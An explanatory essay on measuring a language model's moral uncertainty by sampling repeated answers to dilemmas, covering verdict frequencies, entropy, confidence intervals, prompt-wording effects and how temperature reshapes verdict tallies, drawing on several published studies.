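# Measuring a language model's moral uncertainty from repeated answers, and how decoding settings change the result

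## What it means to sample a model's moral verdict many times

A language model can give different answers to the same moral question, and researchers use this variation to measure its uncertainty. They ask the question many times, sort each answer into a category such as "permissible" or "wrong", and count the answers in each. If 14 of 20 answers are "permissible" and 6 are "wrong", they interpret the split as a sign that the model leans towards "permissible" but is fairly unsure. The method needs only the model's answers, so it works on commercial systems as well as open ones. Whether this interpretation is right depends partly on how the model produces an answer and partly on what "unsure" means for a moral question.

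### From a question to a tally

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A decoding rule picks one token, the software adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the longer text. This process repeats for each token in the answer.

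The usual decoding rule picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a token with a probability of 0.3 is picked about three times in ten. The model computes every later token from the text so far, so an answer that happens to open with "No" will normally go on to give reasons for "no".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a trolley case in which one person will certainly die if Abe turns the trolley, and five people will die if he does not. Suppose an experimenter presents this case in a prompt that ends, "Is it permissible or wrong for Abe to turn the trolley?" The model gives a probability of 0.60 to "Permissible" as the first word of the answer, 0.25 to "Wrong" and 0.15 to "It". (These numbers are invented, and a real model would spread a little probability over thousands of other tokens.) Suppose also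 that "is" always follows "It", and that after "It is" the model gives 0.6 to "permissible" and 0.4 to "wrong". The model can then reach each answer in two ways, so the total probability is 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.69 for "permissible" and 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.31 for "wrong".

The 0.69 is a *verdict probability*: the true chance of a particular verdict under one prompt and one set of decoding settings. A *verdict* is the option, from a fixed set, to which an answer is assigned. Calculating the probability exactly means adding up the probabilities of every answer that gives that verdict. This is easy for one-line answers but infeasible for free text, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. Many providers also do not reveal token probabilities. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) give both reasons for sampling instead in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded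 in LLMs*.

The experimenter runs the prompt 20 times, each time in a fresh conversation, and collects 20 texts. Some consist of the single word "Permissible", while others open with "It is wrong" and go on for a paragraph. The experimenter sorts them into 14 "permissible" and 6 "wrong". The share of "permissible" answers, 14/20 or 0.70, is the *verdict frequency*. It estimates the model's probability of answering "permissible", which is 0.69 here but can't be observed directly. Another 20 runs could easily give 12 or 16 "permissible" answers.

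Twenty answers per question is a realistic sample size. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how eight models respond to 78 moral dilemmas, used 20 independent answers per dilemma to estimate the distributions for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose token probabilities are not available. When token probabilities are available, sampling seems to give similar results. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) used next-token scores to compute how steady a model's moral ratings stay while it plays different characters. As a check, the researchers also drew 50 repeated samples at each of three settings, and the results fell close to the computed curves. This suggests that the calculations are sound, but it leaves open what the probabilities represent.

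A single answer per question cannot measure a model's moral uncertainty. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), an audit of the internal workings of a small open model, kept one answer per prompt at each of six settings. Any difference between two settings could therefore have come from the settings themselves or from chance in sampling a single answer.

Sorting the sampled answers into verdicts can go wrong. Shi and Scherrer (2024) describe a rule-based procedure in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*. The software checks whether the answer matches an option exactly, then whether it matches a variation seen in earlier testing, then combinations of the two. "I would choose option A" and plain "A" count as the same verdict. This works when the prompt requires a short answer.

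Free-form advice is harder to sort into verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave models everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. In one condition the models received only the story, with no instructions, and a second model sorted their replies into five verdicts. When two people independently sorted 100 of those replies, they agreed on only 66.1% of them. With just two categories, whether the reply blames the narrator or not, they agreed on 88.7%. At that second rate, two people would sort about two of every twenty answers differently. The sample deliberately included extra ambiguous replies, so disagreement is probably less common in general, but a result such as 14 of 20 still depends on some judgement calls.

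### Moral uncertainty as the thing to measure

Moral uncertainty is being unsure which act is right even when the facts are known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates factual uncertainty with Jill, a physician treating a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which is which. A laboratory test could settle that question. No test would help with Abe's trolley, because every consequence is already known. Someone who still hesitates there may, for instance, give equal credence (degree of belief) to utilitarianism, which favours saving the greater number, and to a theory that forbids killing an innocent person whatever the gain.

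Philosophers who write about moral uncertainty usually reserve the term for uncertainty about fundamental moral principles. Studies of language models use it more loosely, for any doubt about the right act that remains once the facts are fully stated. Whether a model can be in doubt at all is a separate question. Scherrer and colleagues note that researchers dispute whether language models have agency. Partly for this reason, they present concrete scenarios and study the models' choices instead of asking models to report their own moral traits.

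Van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out that people increasingly consult language models about everyday moral and interpersonal problems, and that some rate the advice as highly as a human counsellor's. Measuring a model's moral uncertainty matters in practice because each of these people typically sees only one answer. If a model's verdict on a dilemma splits 14 to 6 across 20 samples, about three in ten users who ask about it get the opposite advice from the rest, and none of them can tell.

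Developers also set aims for their models that could be checked only by measurement. In *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, the company calls for a nondogmatic approach to ethics and endorses an attempt at "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions". A calibrated model is no more and no less confident than the evidence and arguments warrant. Sampling can put a number on a model's uncertainty, but judging whether the model comes near this aim also requires a view about what the number ought to be, which sampling can't provide.

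The wording of one answer is a poor substitute for repeated sampling when measuring a model's moral uncertainty. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared how people and language models responded to the same allocation dilemmas. People often declined to choose when the considerations were closely balanced, but the models hardly ever expressed indecision. The researchers warn that this may hide morally relevant uncertainty and convey more confidence than human decision-makers would. If every answer sounds decided, we can still look for doubt in how repeated answers differ.

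### Reading the spread as uncertainty

Shi and Scherrer define a model as more certain of an action the more reliably it chooses that action, however confident or hesitant its answers sound. By this measure, a model that chooses the same action every time is fully certain, and one whose choices split evenly has no certainty.

Papers in this literature often summarise a tally by its entropy or its log-odds. *Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is. For two verdicts it runs from 0 bits, when the answer is always the same, to 1 bit, when the answers split evenly. Abe's 14-to-6 tally has an entropy of about 0.88 bits, which is close to the maximum even though one verdict was more than twice as common as the other. *Log-odds* are the logarithm of the ratio of two options' probabilities. Zero means a tie, and the sign shows which option is ahead. Abe's tally gives log-odds of about 0.85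 in favour of "permissible", using the natural logarithm.

Measuring moral uncertainty from repeated answers assumes that the spread of those answers shows how unsure the model is. There is evidence that the spread carries some information about this. In a 2023 survey of 28 models, Scherrer and colleagues found that most models chose the commonsense action in clear cases and divided their answers in ambiguous ones. Using more recent models, van Nuenen and Sachdeva sampled 15 answers to each of 200 dilemmas and computed their entropy on a scale from 0 to 1. Average entropy was low, from 0.043 for GPT-4.1 to 0.157 for DeepSeek V3, so these models mostly gave the same answer each time. But edits to the story that kept its moral conflict intact flipped the verdict more often in dilemmas with higher entropy, with a correlation between 0.37 and 0.71 depending on the model.

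The assumption that the frequency of an answer reflects confidence in it is odd when applied to people. A person who is 70% confident that Abe may turn the trolley, and who has to answer with one word, will say "permissible" all 20 times. Their doubt shows up as hesitation or a willingness to hear the other side. Only something that draws its answers at random would express 70% confidence by saying "wrong" about six times in twenty. A language model with a random decoding rule does draw its answers at random, but whether its probabilities also represent moral confidence is still in question.

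Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, reject the survey researcher's assumption that an even split in answers reflects moral uncertainty. They gave nine models simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial site with a developing chemical leak and must decide whether to enter an intervention code, which its instructions forbid without a manager's approval. They ran each version of the ambiguous dilemmas 100 times. They attribute an even split to "stochastic randomness" in the model's choices and score the model as unreliable. A model that waits for human input on every run scores as fully decisive, and they add that declining to act can be a valid response to moral uncertainty.

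This second point is a bigger problem for the tally than the first. A model that defers every time because it is unsure has an entropy of zero, the same as a model with no doubts. So a wide spread that appears on hard questions and disappears on easy ones is fair evidence of something like uncertainty, but a narrow spread is only weak evidence that there is none. I think the objection to the even split is less decisive for surveys than for agents, because an agent that treats identical emergencies in opposite ways is dangerous whatever the cause. That is an objection to the agent's conduct, though, and doesn't settle whether the model is uncertain.

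### What the experimenter chooses

A result such as "14 of 20" depends on both the model and the set-up, and the experimenter controls four parts of the set-up. One is the *temperature*, a number by which the software divides all next-token scores before turning them into probabilities. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, making likely tokens likelier, and a temperature above 1 flattens it. At zero the software takes the top token, so every sample should give the same verdict. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) uses non-zero temperatures for this reason. In practice, hosted models sometimes vary even at zero. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) covers ten model configurations, each sampled three times on each of 100 scenarios. Some configurations ran at temperature zero and others at the provider's default. The verdict changed between samples on 0 to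 7 scenarios per configuration, and the paper reports modest variation even at temperature zero. Libert and colleagues report a larger effect, with temperature alone changing the rate at which models broke rules by up to 48 percentage points.

Truncation, the removal of unlikely tokens before the draw, also changes the tally. The most common form is *top-p*, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In Abe's case, a top-p of 0.8 would keep "Permissible" and "Wrong" as first words and remove "It", along with every answer that begins with that word. Temperature and top-p are both *decoding settings*, the rules that turn next-token probabilities into a chosen token.

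Many applications put a *system prompt* before the user's question to set the model's role or rules, such as "You are a cautious legal assistant", and the model computes its probabilities from that text as well as from the dilemma. A model may also give a *refusal*, a response that declines to give any of the verdicts on offer. An experimenter can discard refusals, ask again, or count them as a separate category. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) asked each question six times and treated refusals as a third option, which raised the highest possible entropy from that of two options to that of three.

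No choice of decoding settings undoes the effects of a model's training. A *base model* is one that its developer has trained only to predict text. *Chat tuning* is all the later training that makes a model follow instructions and converse, including supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, and reinforcement learning, which makes answers that score well more probable. Nearly every model that people consult about moral questions has gone through chat tuning. A base model's split on the trolley case plausibly reflects, in part, how the writers of its training text were divided. Suppose chat tuning then moves the probability of "permissible" from 0.69 to 0.97. The tally would now suggest near-certainty, but no number of answers could show whether the training had changed the model's assessment of Abe's choice or had only made one style of answer more likely.

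## Estimating verdict probabilities from a limited number of samples

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a verdict probability. An experimenter who saw only the 14-to-6 tally in Abe's case could not rule out that the two verdicts were equally likely. How much an experimenter can learn from a tally depends on the number of answers, whose effect ordinary statistics can describe, and on how the experimenter collects them.

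### The MoralChoice survey

Scherrer and colleagues developed the method for their 2023 survey, MoralChoice. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, which are the verdicts. The researchers call an action's verdict probability its *action likelihood*.

Researchers estimate the probability that a model gives a particular verdict by that verdict's frequency in M sampled answers, a Monte Carlo estimate. If the answers are sorted into verdicts correctly, the estimate equals the true probability on average, whatever M is. A smaller M makes individual estimates vary more around that probability.

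*Action entropy* is the entropy of these likelihoods:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum is over the available actions, and p is the likelihood of each. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. An 80–20 split between two actions has an entropy of about 0.7 bits, which the researchers use as their threshold for counting a model as certain.

The survey has 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, in which one action is clearly better, and 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, in which neither is. In one low-ambiguity scenario, a driver can wait for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit them. In one high-ambiguity scenario, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. GPT-4 drafted the low-ambiguity scenarios, and the researchers kept those in which at least two of three human annotators found one action clearly preferable. They wrote 100 high-ambiguity scenarios by hand, generated many more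 with another OpenAI model, and removed duplicates and incoherent cases.

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* tested 28 models from seven companies, ranging from a Google model with 80 million parameters to GPT-4, all of which had already had some tuning for instructions or dialogue. Because models are sensitive to the form of a question, the study presented each scenario in six forms: three styles of question (choose a letter, repeat the chosen action, compare the two actions), each with the actions in both orders. It asked every question in an empty context at temperature 1, and collected 10 answers per form in high-ambiguity scenarios and 5 in low-ambiguity ones. This makes 60 or 30 answers per scenario and about 61,000 per model. For each form, the share of valid answers that chose an action is the estimate of that action's probability. The average of the six estimates, with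 equal weights, is the *marginal action likelihood*.

The models generally made commonsense choices in clear cases and gave divided answers in ambiguous ones, but there were exceptions to both patterns. In the low-ambiguity scenarios, six of the smallest models were much less certain than the rest. In some of these scenarios, often involving sports or games, at least seven of the 28 models strongly preferred the action that the annotators had rejected, such as faking a foul in basketball. In the high-ambiguity scenarios, seven models, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's claude-v1.3, showed a clear preference in most cases, with an average entropy of 0.7 bits. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also agreed closely with one another, with correlations of at least 0.75. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences gave these models their shared leaning, but the survey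 did not test this. All of the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are more dated than the procedure.

### Sampling error in a tally

If the M answers are independent draws with the same verdict probability p, the number with that verdict follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in M tosses of a weighted coin. The verdict frequency then has a standard error, or typical distance from p, of √(p(1 − p)/M). For p = 0.7 and M = 10 this is 0.145, and the probability of a tally of 7 is 0.27, compared with 0.20 for 6 and 0.23 for 8.

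The experimenter knows the tally and wants p. The simplest interval, the frequency plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly for small samples. After ten identical answers it has zero width, as if ten answers had proved certainty. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every value of p for which the observed frequency f lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from p itself. Solving for p gives

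(f + z²/2M ± z√(f(1 − f)/M + z²/4M²)) / (1 + z²/M), with z = 1.96.

If a model answers "permissible" in 7 of 10 samples, the 95% interval for its probability of giving that answer runs from 0.40 to 0.89. The model might answer "wrong" slightly more often than "permissible", or it might answer "permissible" nearly nine times in ten. For 70 of 100 samples, the interval runs from 0.60 to 0.78. Even if all 10 of 10 answers are "permissible", the probability could be as low as 0.72.

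Small samples can also miss a verdict. A verdict the model gives a quarter of the time has a 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%, chance of not appearing in ten answers. In five answers, the number Scherrer and colleagues collected for each form of a low-ambiguity question, the chance is 24%. Pooling the six forms nearly eliminates this risk for the scenario as a whole, but the risk remains when comparing one form with another.

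To estimate p within five percentage points either way, at 95% confidence, an experimenter needs about

M = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.05²

answers. The worst case is an even split, which needs 385. At p = 0.7 the number is 323, and at p = 0.9 it is 139. Halving the margin quadruples the number. A comparison of two settings, such as two temperatures, needs up to 769 answers in each setting for a five-point margin on the difference, because both tallies contribute error.

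A survey needs far fewer answers per question to estimate an average. With 60 answers, the margin for one MoralChoice scenario can be as wide as 13 points. Over 680 scenarios the errors largely cancel, and the margin on a model's average falls to about half a point. The survey can therefore compare models on these scenarios with some confidence, but it gives only a rough estimate of how a particular model answers the question about the dying mother. Some more recent work samples much more heavily. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sent 150,000 queries to each of 106 models across 625 scenarios, an average of 240 per scenario. It treats each model's values as a distribution, on the grounds that a single average hides how much the model's answers vary. With 240 answers to one question, the margin for an even split would be about six points.

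Log-odds are less stable than frequencies when M is small. If seven of ten answers give the same verdict, the log-odds are 0.85 with a standard error of √(1/7 + 1/3) = 0.69, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 2.2. A unanimous tally has infinite log-odds. The usual correction adds half an answer to each count, which turns 10–0 into 10.5–0.5 and gives log-odds of about 3.0. Adding a whole answer to each count gives 2.4. The estimate for a near-unanimous tally therefore depends considerably on the correction used.

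### Entropy from small tallies

Entropy calculated from a tally of answers tends to be too low. A single answer always gives an entropy of zero, whatever the model's true verdict probabilities. Two answers from a model evenly split between two verdicts agree half the time, giving 0 bits, and differ half the time, giving 1 bit, so the estimate averages 0.5 bits when the true entropy is 1 bit. For larger samples, the estimate is too low by roughly (K − 1)/(2M) nats on average, where K is the number of possible verdicts and M is the number of answers. A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

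| Answers (M) | 95% interval when 70% are "permissible" | Chance of missing a verdict with probability 0.25 | Approximate entropy shortfall, two verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 to 0.89 | 5.6% | 0.07 bits |
| 20 | 0.48 to 0.85 | 0.3% | 0.04 bits |
| 100 | 0.60 to 0.78 | practically zero | 0.007 bits |
| 400 | 0.65 to 0.74 | practically zero | 0.002 bits |

Entropy estimated from a few answers tends to be too low, and averaging over many questions does not remove this error because it tends in the same direction each time. This matters when comparing averages based on different numbers of answers. In MoralChoice, the entropy for a single question form is based on five answers in low-ambiguity scenarios and ten in high-ambiguity ones. For a model that splits evenly, five answers give an expected entropy of 0.83 bits instead of 1. Small samples also exaggerate differences between question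 forms. Six forms with the same verdict probability will produce slightly different tallies by chance, so a perfectly consistent model looks a little inconsistent.

The formula can also overstate the shortfall when a model uses only some of the available verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva computed entropies over five verdicts and divided by log 5. With K = 5 and M = 15, the formula gives a normalized shortfall of 0.08, about twice GPT-4.1's average normalized entropy of 0.043. The formula assumes that every verdict has a fair chance of appearing, but GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict nearly every time on most of these dilemmas. If the model uses only two verdicts, the shortfall is about 0.02. K should count the verdicts that the model actually uses, though a small sample may not include all of them.

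### Telling chance flips from real ones

Repeated answers also give a baseline for measuring other effects. If a model reverses its verdict after a small edit to the story, the experimenter needs to know how often it reverses with no edit. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured this on 2,939 Reddit dilemmas, running each one three times through each of four models at temperature 0.4. The three verdicts were not all the same on 3.9% of dilemmas for GPT-4.1, 6.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 9.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 13.4% for DeepSeek V3.

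Three runs give little information about any one dilemma, since a 75–25 split produces three identical verdicts 44% of the time. Different patterns can also produce the same overall rate of disagreement. DeepSeek V3's 13.4% could come from a minority verdict that appears about 5% of the time on every dilemma, or from an even split on 18% of dilemmas and the same verdict every time on the rest.

The researchers then tried eleven edits to each story and asked for a new verdict after each. After surface edits, such as changing the weather, 7.5% of verdicts differed from the most common verdict in the three original runs. After the story was retold from another point of view, 24.3% did. They conclude that the effect of surface edits is largely within the models' own noise, while the effect of point of view clearly exceeds it.

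The conclusion about surface edits needs qualifying. Self-disagreement counts any difference among three runs, whereas a flip is a difference between one new answer and the majority of three old ones. If an edit has no effect and the model divides its answers between two verdicts, the rarer of which has probability q, the expected flip rate is (1 + 4q(1 − q))/3 times the self-disagreement rate, or between one third and two thirds of it. For DeepSeek V3, chance alone would flip between 4.5% and 8.9% of verdicts, and surface edits flipped 8.2%. For GPT-4.1, chance would flip between 1.3% and 2.6%, and surface edits flipped 7.3%. Chance can therefore explain the surface flips in DeepSeek V3, the least consistent model, but trivial edits seem to have a small real effect on GPT-4.1, the most consistent one.

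The correlation between entropy and flips falls from 0.37–0.71 to 0.23–0.49 when the researchers calculate entropy from runs 2 to 15 and count flips against run 1. Keeping the runs separate prevents one unusual answer from both raising the entropy and changing the reference verdict. The correlation remains positive in all four models, so a dilemma that splits a model's answers in one set of runs tends to be unstable in another.

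Entropy predicts which verdicts flip, but part of this link is mechanical, because a dilemma with split answers will often get a different verdict on the next run even if nobody edits the story. At an entropy of 0.4, the fitted flip rates range from 35% to 55% across models. If the answers at that entropy were split between two verdicts, two runs of the unedited story would disagree about 45% of the time, so the edits appear to add little. At an entropy of 0.05, the fitted rates range from 15% to 25%, while chance would produce only about 3%. The link is therefore weak evidence that uncertainty makes a model easier to sway.

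### Repeats at a larger scale

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, made 1,353,104 calls to ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, which differ in the model and how much it reasons before answering. The questions came from 20 established dilemmas on topics such as sacrificing one person for others, redistribution and assisted dying. Every call used temperature 1, with no tools or earlier conversation. Only the two Gemini models had a system prompt, which was a one-line formatting instruction.

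Each dilemma offers two courses of action. In one part of the study, the models rated how acceptable each course was, using 24 forms of the question that combined two number scales, three wordings, two scale directions and the two courses. A model's stance is its average rating of one course minus its average rating of the other, on a scale from −1 to 1. In other parts, the models answered two-option questions built from 226 templates, or stated a decision in free text, and a separate model sorted the free-text decisions into verdicts.

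Most of the calls went toward varying the questions, and each exact prompt usually ran four to eight times. The main analysis uses only 18 dilemmas because two others, both about a vet, triggered refusals in some models. Huang calculates intervals by resampling the dilemmas, since more calls about the same 18 would not show how the models handle new ones. With so few dilemmas, the intervals are still slightly too narrow. In a simulation, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time.

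In the graded ratings, 40.0% of repeated prompts got the same rating every time, even at temperature 1. The share ranged from 9.5% to 78.5% across configurations. Random sampling can produce identical answers, since a model that gives one rating 83% of the time will give it five times in a row about 40% of the time.

Huang also sent identical two-option prompts again, days to weeks later, for three configurations. The answers agreed in 97.5% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 after four weeks, 98.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 after two weeks, and 85.6% for GPT-5.6-Luna after three to fourteen days. Random variation explains the GPT-5.6-Luna result better than a change in the model does. If a minority verdict had an 8% chance on every prompt, two draws from an unchanged model would agree about 85% of the time. GPT-5.6-Luna's average stance, calculated from a subset of these prompts, also moved by less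 than 0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.024 to 0.026.

### What makes repeated answers independent

The binomial formulas apply only if each answer is an independent draw from the same distribution. Each sample therefore needs a new conversation, or earlier verdicts would influence later ones. Scherrer et al. and Huang both used a new conversation for each sample.

Repeated answers are not independent if the software stores the first one and returns it whenever the same prompt arrives. Twenty calls then produce one draw, and the Wilson interval for 20 answers is far too narrow. Reusing a fixed random seed can have the same effect. Some services store only the model's calculations on the prompt, which is harmless because each answer is still drawn at random. Twenty identical answers could come from a stored reply or from a very certain model, so the experimenter has to check the settings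 to tell which.

The model must also stay the same while the answers are collected. Companies can update a model without changing its name, which is why Scherrer and colleagues recorded the date of every query. Huang reports that the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted over several weeks under the same identifier, and that it began to refuse the two vet cases. Only one of Huang's ten models had a date in its identifier. If all the answers for one setting are collected in July and all those for another in August, any drift in the model will look like an effect of the setting. Alternating between the settings avoids this.

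Leaving some answers out of the count can also bias the estimate. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its highest reasoning level, Huang's strict sorting rule failed to classify 2,400 of the 6,912 answers to the main yes/no questions. A more lenient rule classified all but one of these, in which the model had put its answer in bold or italics with a full stop inside the markers. The strict rule classified between 44% and 78% of answers, depending on the question type, and a larger share on dilemmas where the model held a stronger stance. The remaining answers were therefore not a random sample of the model's answers, and collecting more would not have corrected this.

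### Why more samples of one wording do not help

Repeated sampling estimates the verdict probability for one exact prompt. Suppose a model answers "permissible" 90% of the time when that option comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. A thousand answers to the first version will usually give a frequency within about two points of 0.90, but they won't show that the probability falls to 0.50 when the order is reversed.

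The effect of wording shows up clearly in the formula for the error. If an experimenter draws F wordings at random from all the reasonable ones and collects M answers to each, the variance of the overall average is

(variance between wordings)/F + (average of p(1 − p))/(F × M).

Collecting more answers to each wording of a question reduces the sampling error but not the error from the choice of wordings. If the probability of a verdict is typically 0.7 and has a standard deviation of 0.2 across wordings, 60 answers to one wording give a standard error of about 0.21, while ten answers to each of six wordings give about 0.10.

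Huang's ratings give some idea of how large the first term is in practice. In the median configuration, 90.2% of the variance between question forms came from the forms themselves and 9.8% from random variation between repeats. Unlimited repeats would therefore reduce the standard deviation by only about 5%. The largest part of the variance between forms, 44.6%, came from whether the question asked what was acceptable, what was right or what one should do. The proportions may differ for yes/no verdicts.

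Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found a similar gap for verdicts. On 100 unedited stories, GPT-4.1 changed 39% of its verdicts when they moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, and 21% when they asked for the explanation before the verdict. The stories were split equally among four types of verdict, which over-represented cases where everyone or no one is at fault. Those verdicts change most easily, so the rates would probably be lower on ordinary posts. Both measured rates are still far above GPT-4.1's self-disagreement rate of 3.9%, and a researcher who had sampled only one version of the prompt would have concluded that its verdicts were very stable.

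The marginal action likelihood in MoralChoice deals with this by averaging over wordings, which requires choosing which wordings to include and how much weight to give each. Scherrer and colleagues point out that nobody has a natural distribution of the ways users phrase a question, and that different weights can lead to different conclusions.

Averaging over question forms can also make an inconsistent model look uncertain. A model that always picks the first-listed action has an entropy of zero on each form, but over both orders its answers split evenly and the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a truly undecided model. Scherrer and colleagues therefore also report the average of the entropies for the separate forms and a consistency score, which falls as the answers to each form move away from the average over all forms. These measures distinguish small models that looked equally unsure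 on the low-ambiguity questions. Three small OpenAI models gave firm answers that changed with the order of the options and the style of the question, whereas the smallest Google and BigScience models were unsure in much the same way on every form.

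## How temperature changes verdict frequencies

Researchers have sampled moral verdicts at different temperatures. Scherrer and colleagues used 1, as did Huang. Libert and colleagues used 0.7 for their simulated jobs, van Nuenen and Sachdeva used 0.4 for their consistency test, and *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* used 0.1. The same model can give very different verdict frequencies at these settings, so a tally means little without its temperature. When a single token settles the verdict, a short formula predicts the change exactly. The formula fails if the model writes other text first, and changing the temperature can then even reverse which verdict is more common.

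### The formula for a single token

At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which can be any number. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. At temperature T, the probability of token i is

p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the score of token i and the sum runs over all tokens. At T = 1 the scores go in unchanged. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores, and the exponential function turns wider gaps into larger ratios between probabilities.

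Suppose that only two tokens matter, A and B, and each is a complete verdict. Both probabilities have the same denominator, so it cancels when one is divided by the other:

p_A(T) / p_B(T) = exp((z_A − z_B) / T)

The log-odds of verdict A over verdict B are (z_A − z_B)/T, where z_A and z_B are the model's raw scores for the two verdicts. Changing the temperature from 1 to T therefore divides the log-odds by T, which is the same as raising the odds to the power 1/T. An experimenter can apply this rule using log-probabilities at T = 1 instead of raw scores, because the two differ only by a constant that cancels in the subtraction.

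If a model gives verdict A 80% of the time at T = 1, the odds of A are 4 to 1 and the log-odds are 1.39. At T = 0.5, the log-odds double to 2.77 and the odds become 4² = 16 to 1.

| Temperature | Odds of A to B | Split between A and B | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 67/33 | 0.92 bits |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80/20 | 0.72 bits |
| 0.7 | 7.2 to 1 | 88/12 | 0.53 bits |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 94/6 | 0.32 bits |
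| 0.1 | about a million to 1 | practically 100/0 | practically 0 |

Under Scherrer and colleagues' threshold of 0.7 bits, this model falls just short of counting as certain at T = 1 but easily counts as certain at T = 0.7, although the model itself is the same.

Temperature affects how far ahead the leading verdict is, but not which verdict leads. It has the largest effect on moderately uneven splits. Lowering T from 1 to 0.5 moves a two-way split by at most 15 points, which happens when the split at T = 1 is about 74/26. The same change moves a 99/1 split by less than one point, and raising T from 1 to 2 moves it only to 91/9. An exact tie stays a tie at every temperature above zero.

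With three or more options, the rule still holds for each pair, but the frequency of the second most likely verdict can rise and then fall as the temperature drops. Suppose three verdicts have probabilities of 0.45, 0.44 and 0.11 at T = 1. At T = 0.5, the second verdict's probability rises to 0.47 because the third verdict becomes much less likely. The second verdict's probability is back to 0.44 at T = 0.1, and it approaches zero as T does.

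The rule also works in reverse, so an experimenter can convert a frequency from one temperature to another by multiplying the log-odds. The two frequencies can differ a lot. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured a self-disagreement rate of 13.4% for DeepSeek V3 at T = 0.4, which is roughly what we would see if the minority verdict had a 5% chance on every dilemma. If a single token settled each verdict, that chance would rise to about 24% at T = 1, and three runs would disagree on about 54% of dilemmas.

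### Verdicts in the first token

Studies that ask for a number or a letter before anything else come closest to meeting the formula's conditions. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, the role-playing models answered a standard psychological questionnaire about moral values and had to begin each answer with a rating from 0 to 5. The researchers computed each rating's probability by applying the softmax formula to those six digits alone, so one set of next-token probabilities gave the distribution of ratings at every temperature without further sampling.

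The researchers drew these curves for five OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1 Nano to GPT-4o. They checked the curves with 50 repeated samples from the smallest model in each of the two series, at T = 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. OpenAI's service returns only the 20 most likely tokens, so when one of the six digits was missing, the researchers gave it the lowest probability on the list. This slightly exaggerates the spread. The samples closely matched the curves, which is good evidence that these services apply temperature as the formula describes for verdicts in the first token.

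The study's main comparison of 15 models used T = 0.1, where the formula multiplies all log-odds by ten. A model that splits 70/30 between two neighbouring ratings at T = 1 would favour the more common one by about 4,800 to 1 at T = 0.1, so ten repeated answers would almost always be identical. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was roughly 33 times steadier than the least steady models in this comparison, but a model that is steady at T = 0.1 may not be steady at T = 1. The ranking may still hold at higher temperatures, since the curves for the five OpenAI models did not cross within the range studied, but there is no such check for the Claude models.

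### Verdicts that follow other text

Most people who ask a model about a moral problem get an answer in sentences, and the verdict may come at the end. Temperature then affects the choice of every token leading up to it. The formula still applies to each token but not to the verdict, because many different texts can lead to the same verdict.

Suppose a model opens its answer about Abe's trolley with "Yes" with probability 0.4, and with "No", "Abe" or "Killing" with probability 0.2 each. "Yes" always leads to the verdict "permissible", and the other three always lead to "wrong". At T = 1 the verdict is "wrong" 60% of the time. At T = 0.5 the software squares the four probabilities, which gives "permissible" a weight of 0.16 and "wrong" a weight of 3 × 0.04 = 0.12. After rescaling, the verdict is "permissible" 57% of the time and "wrong" 43% of the time. Greedy decoding always takes the most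 likely token, so every answer opens with "Yes" and the verdict is always "permissible".

The log-odds of "permissible" over "wrong" in this example are

(log 2)/T − log 3

The log 2 comes from "Yes" being twice as likely as any other single opening. The log 3 comes from the three openings that lead to "wrong", and it does not depend on temperature. The two verdicts are equally common at T = log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. "Permissible" is more common below that temperature, and "wrong" is more common above it. Raising the temperature therefore favors a verdict that the model can reach through many moderately likely openings over one that relies on a single very likely opening.

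Lowering the temperature can also increase the spread of verdicts, so an experimenter who lowers it to reduce noise may get more noise instead. The entropy in this example is 0.97 bits at T = 1, rises to 1 bit at T = 0.63, and is still 0.99 bits at T = 0.5. It approaches zero only as the temperature does.

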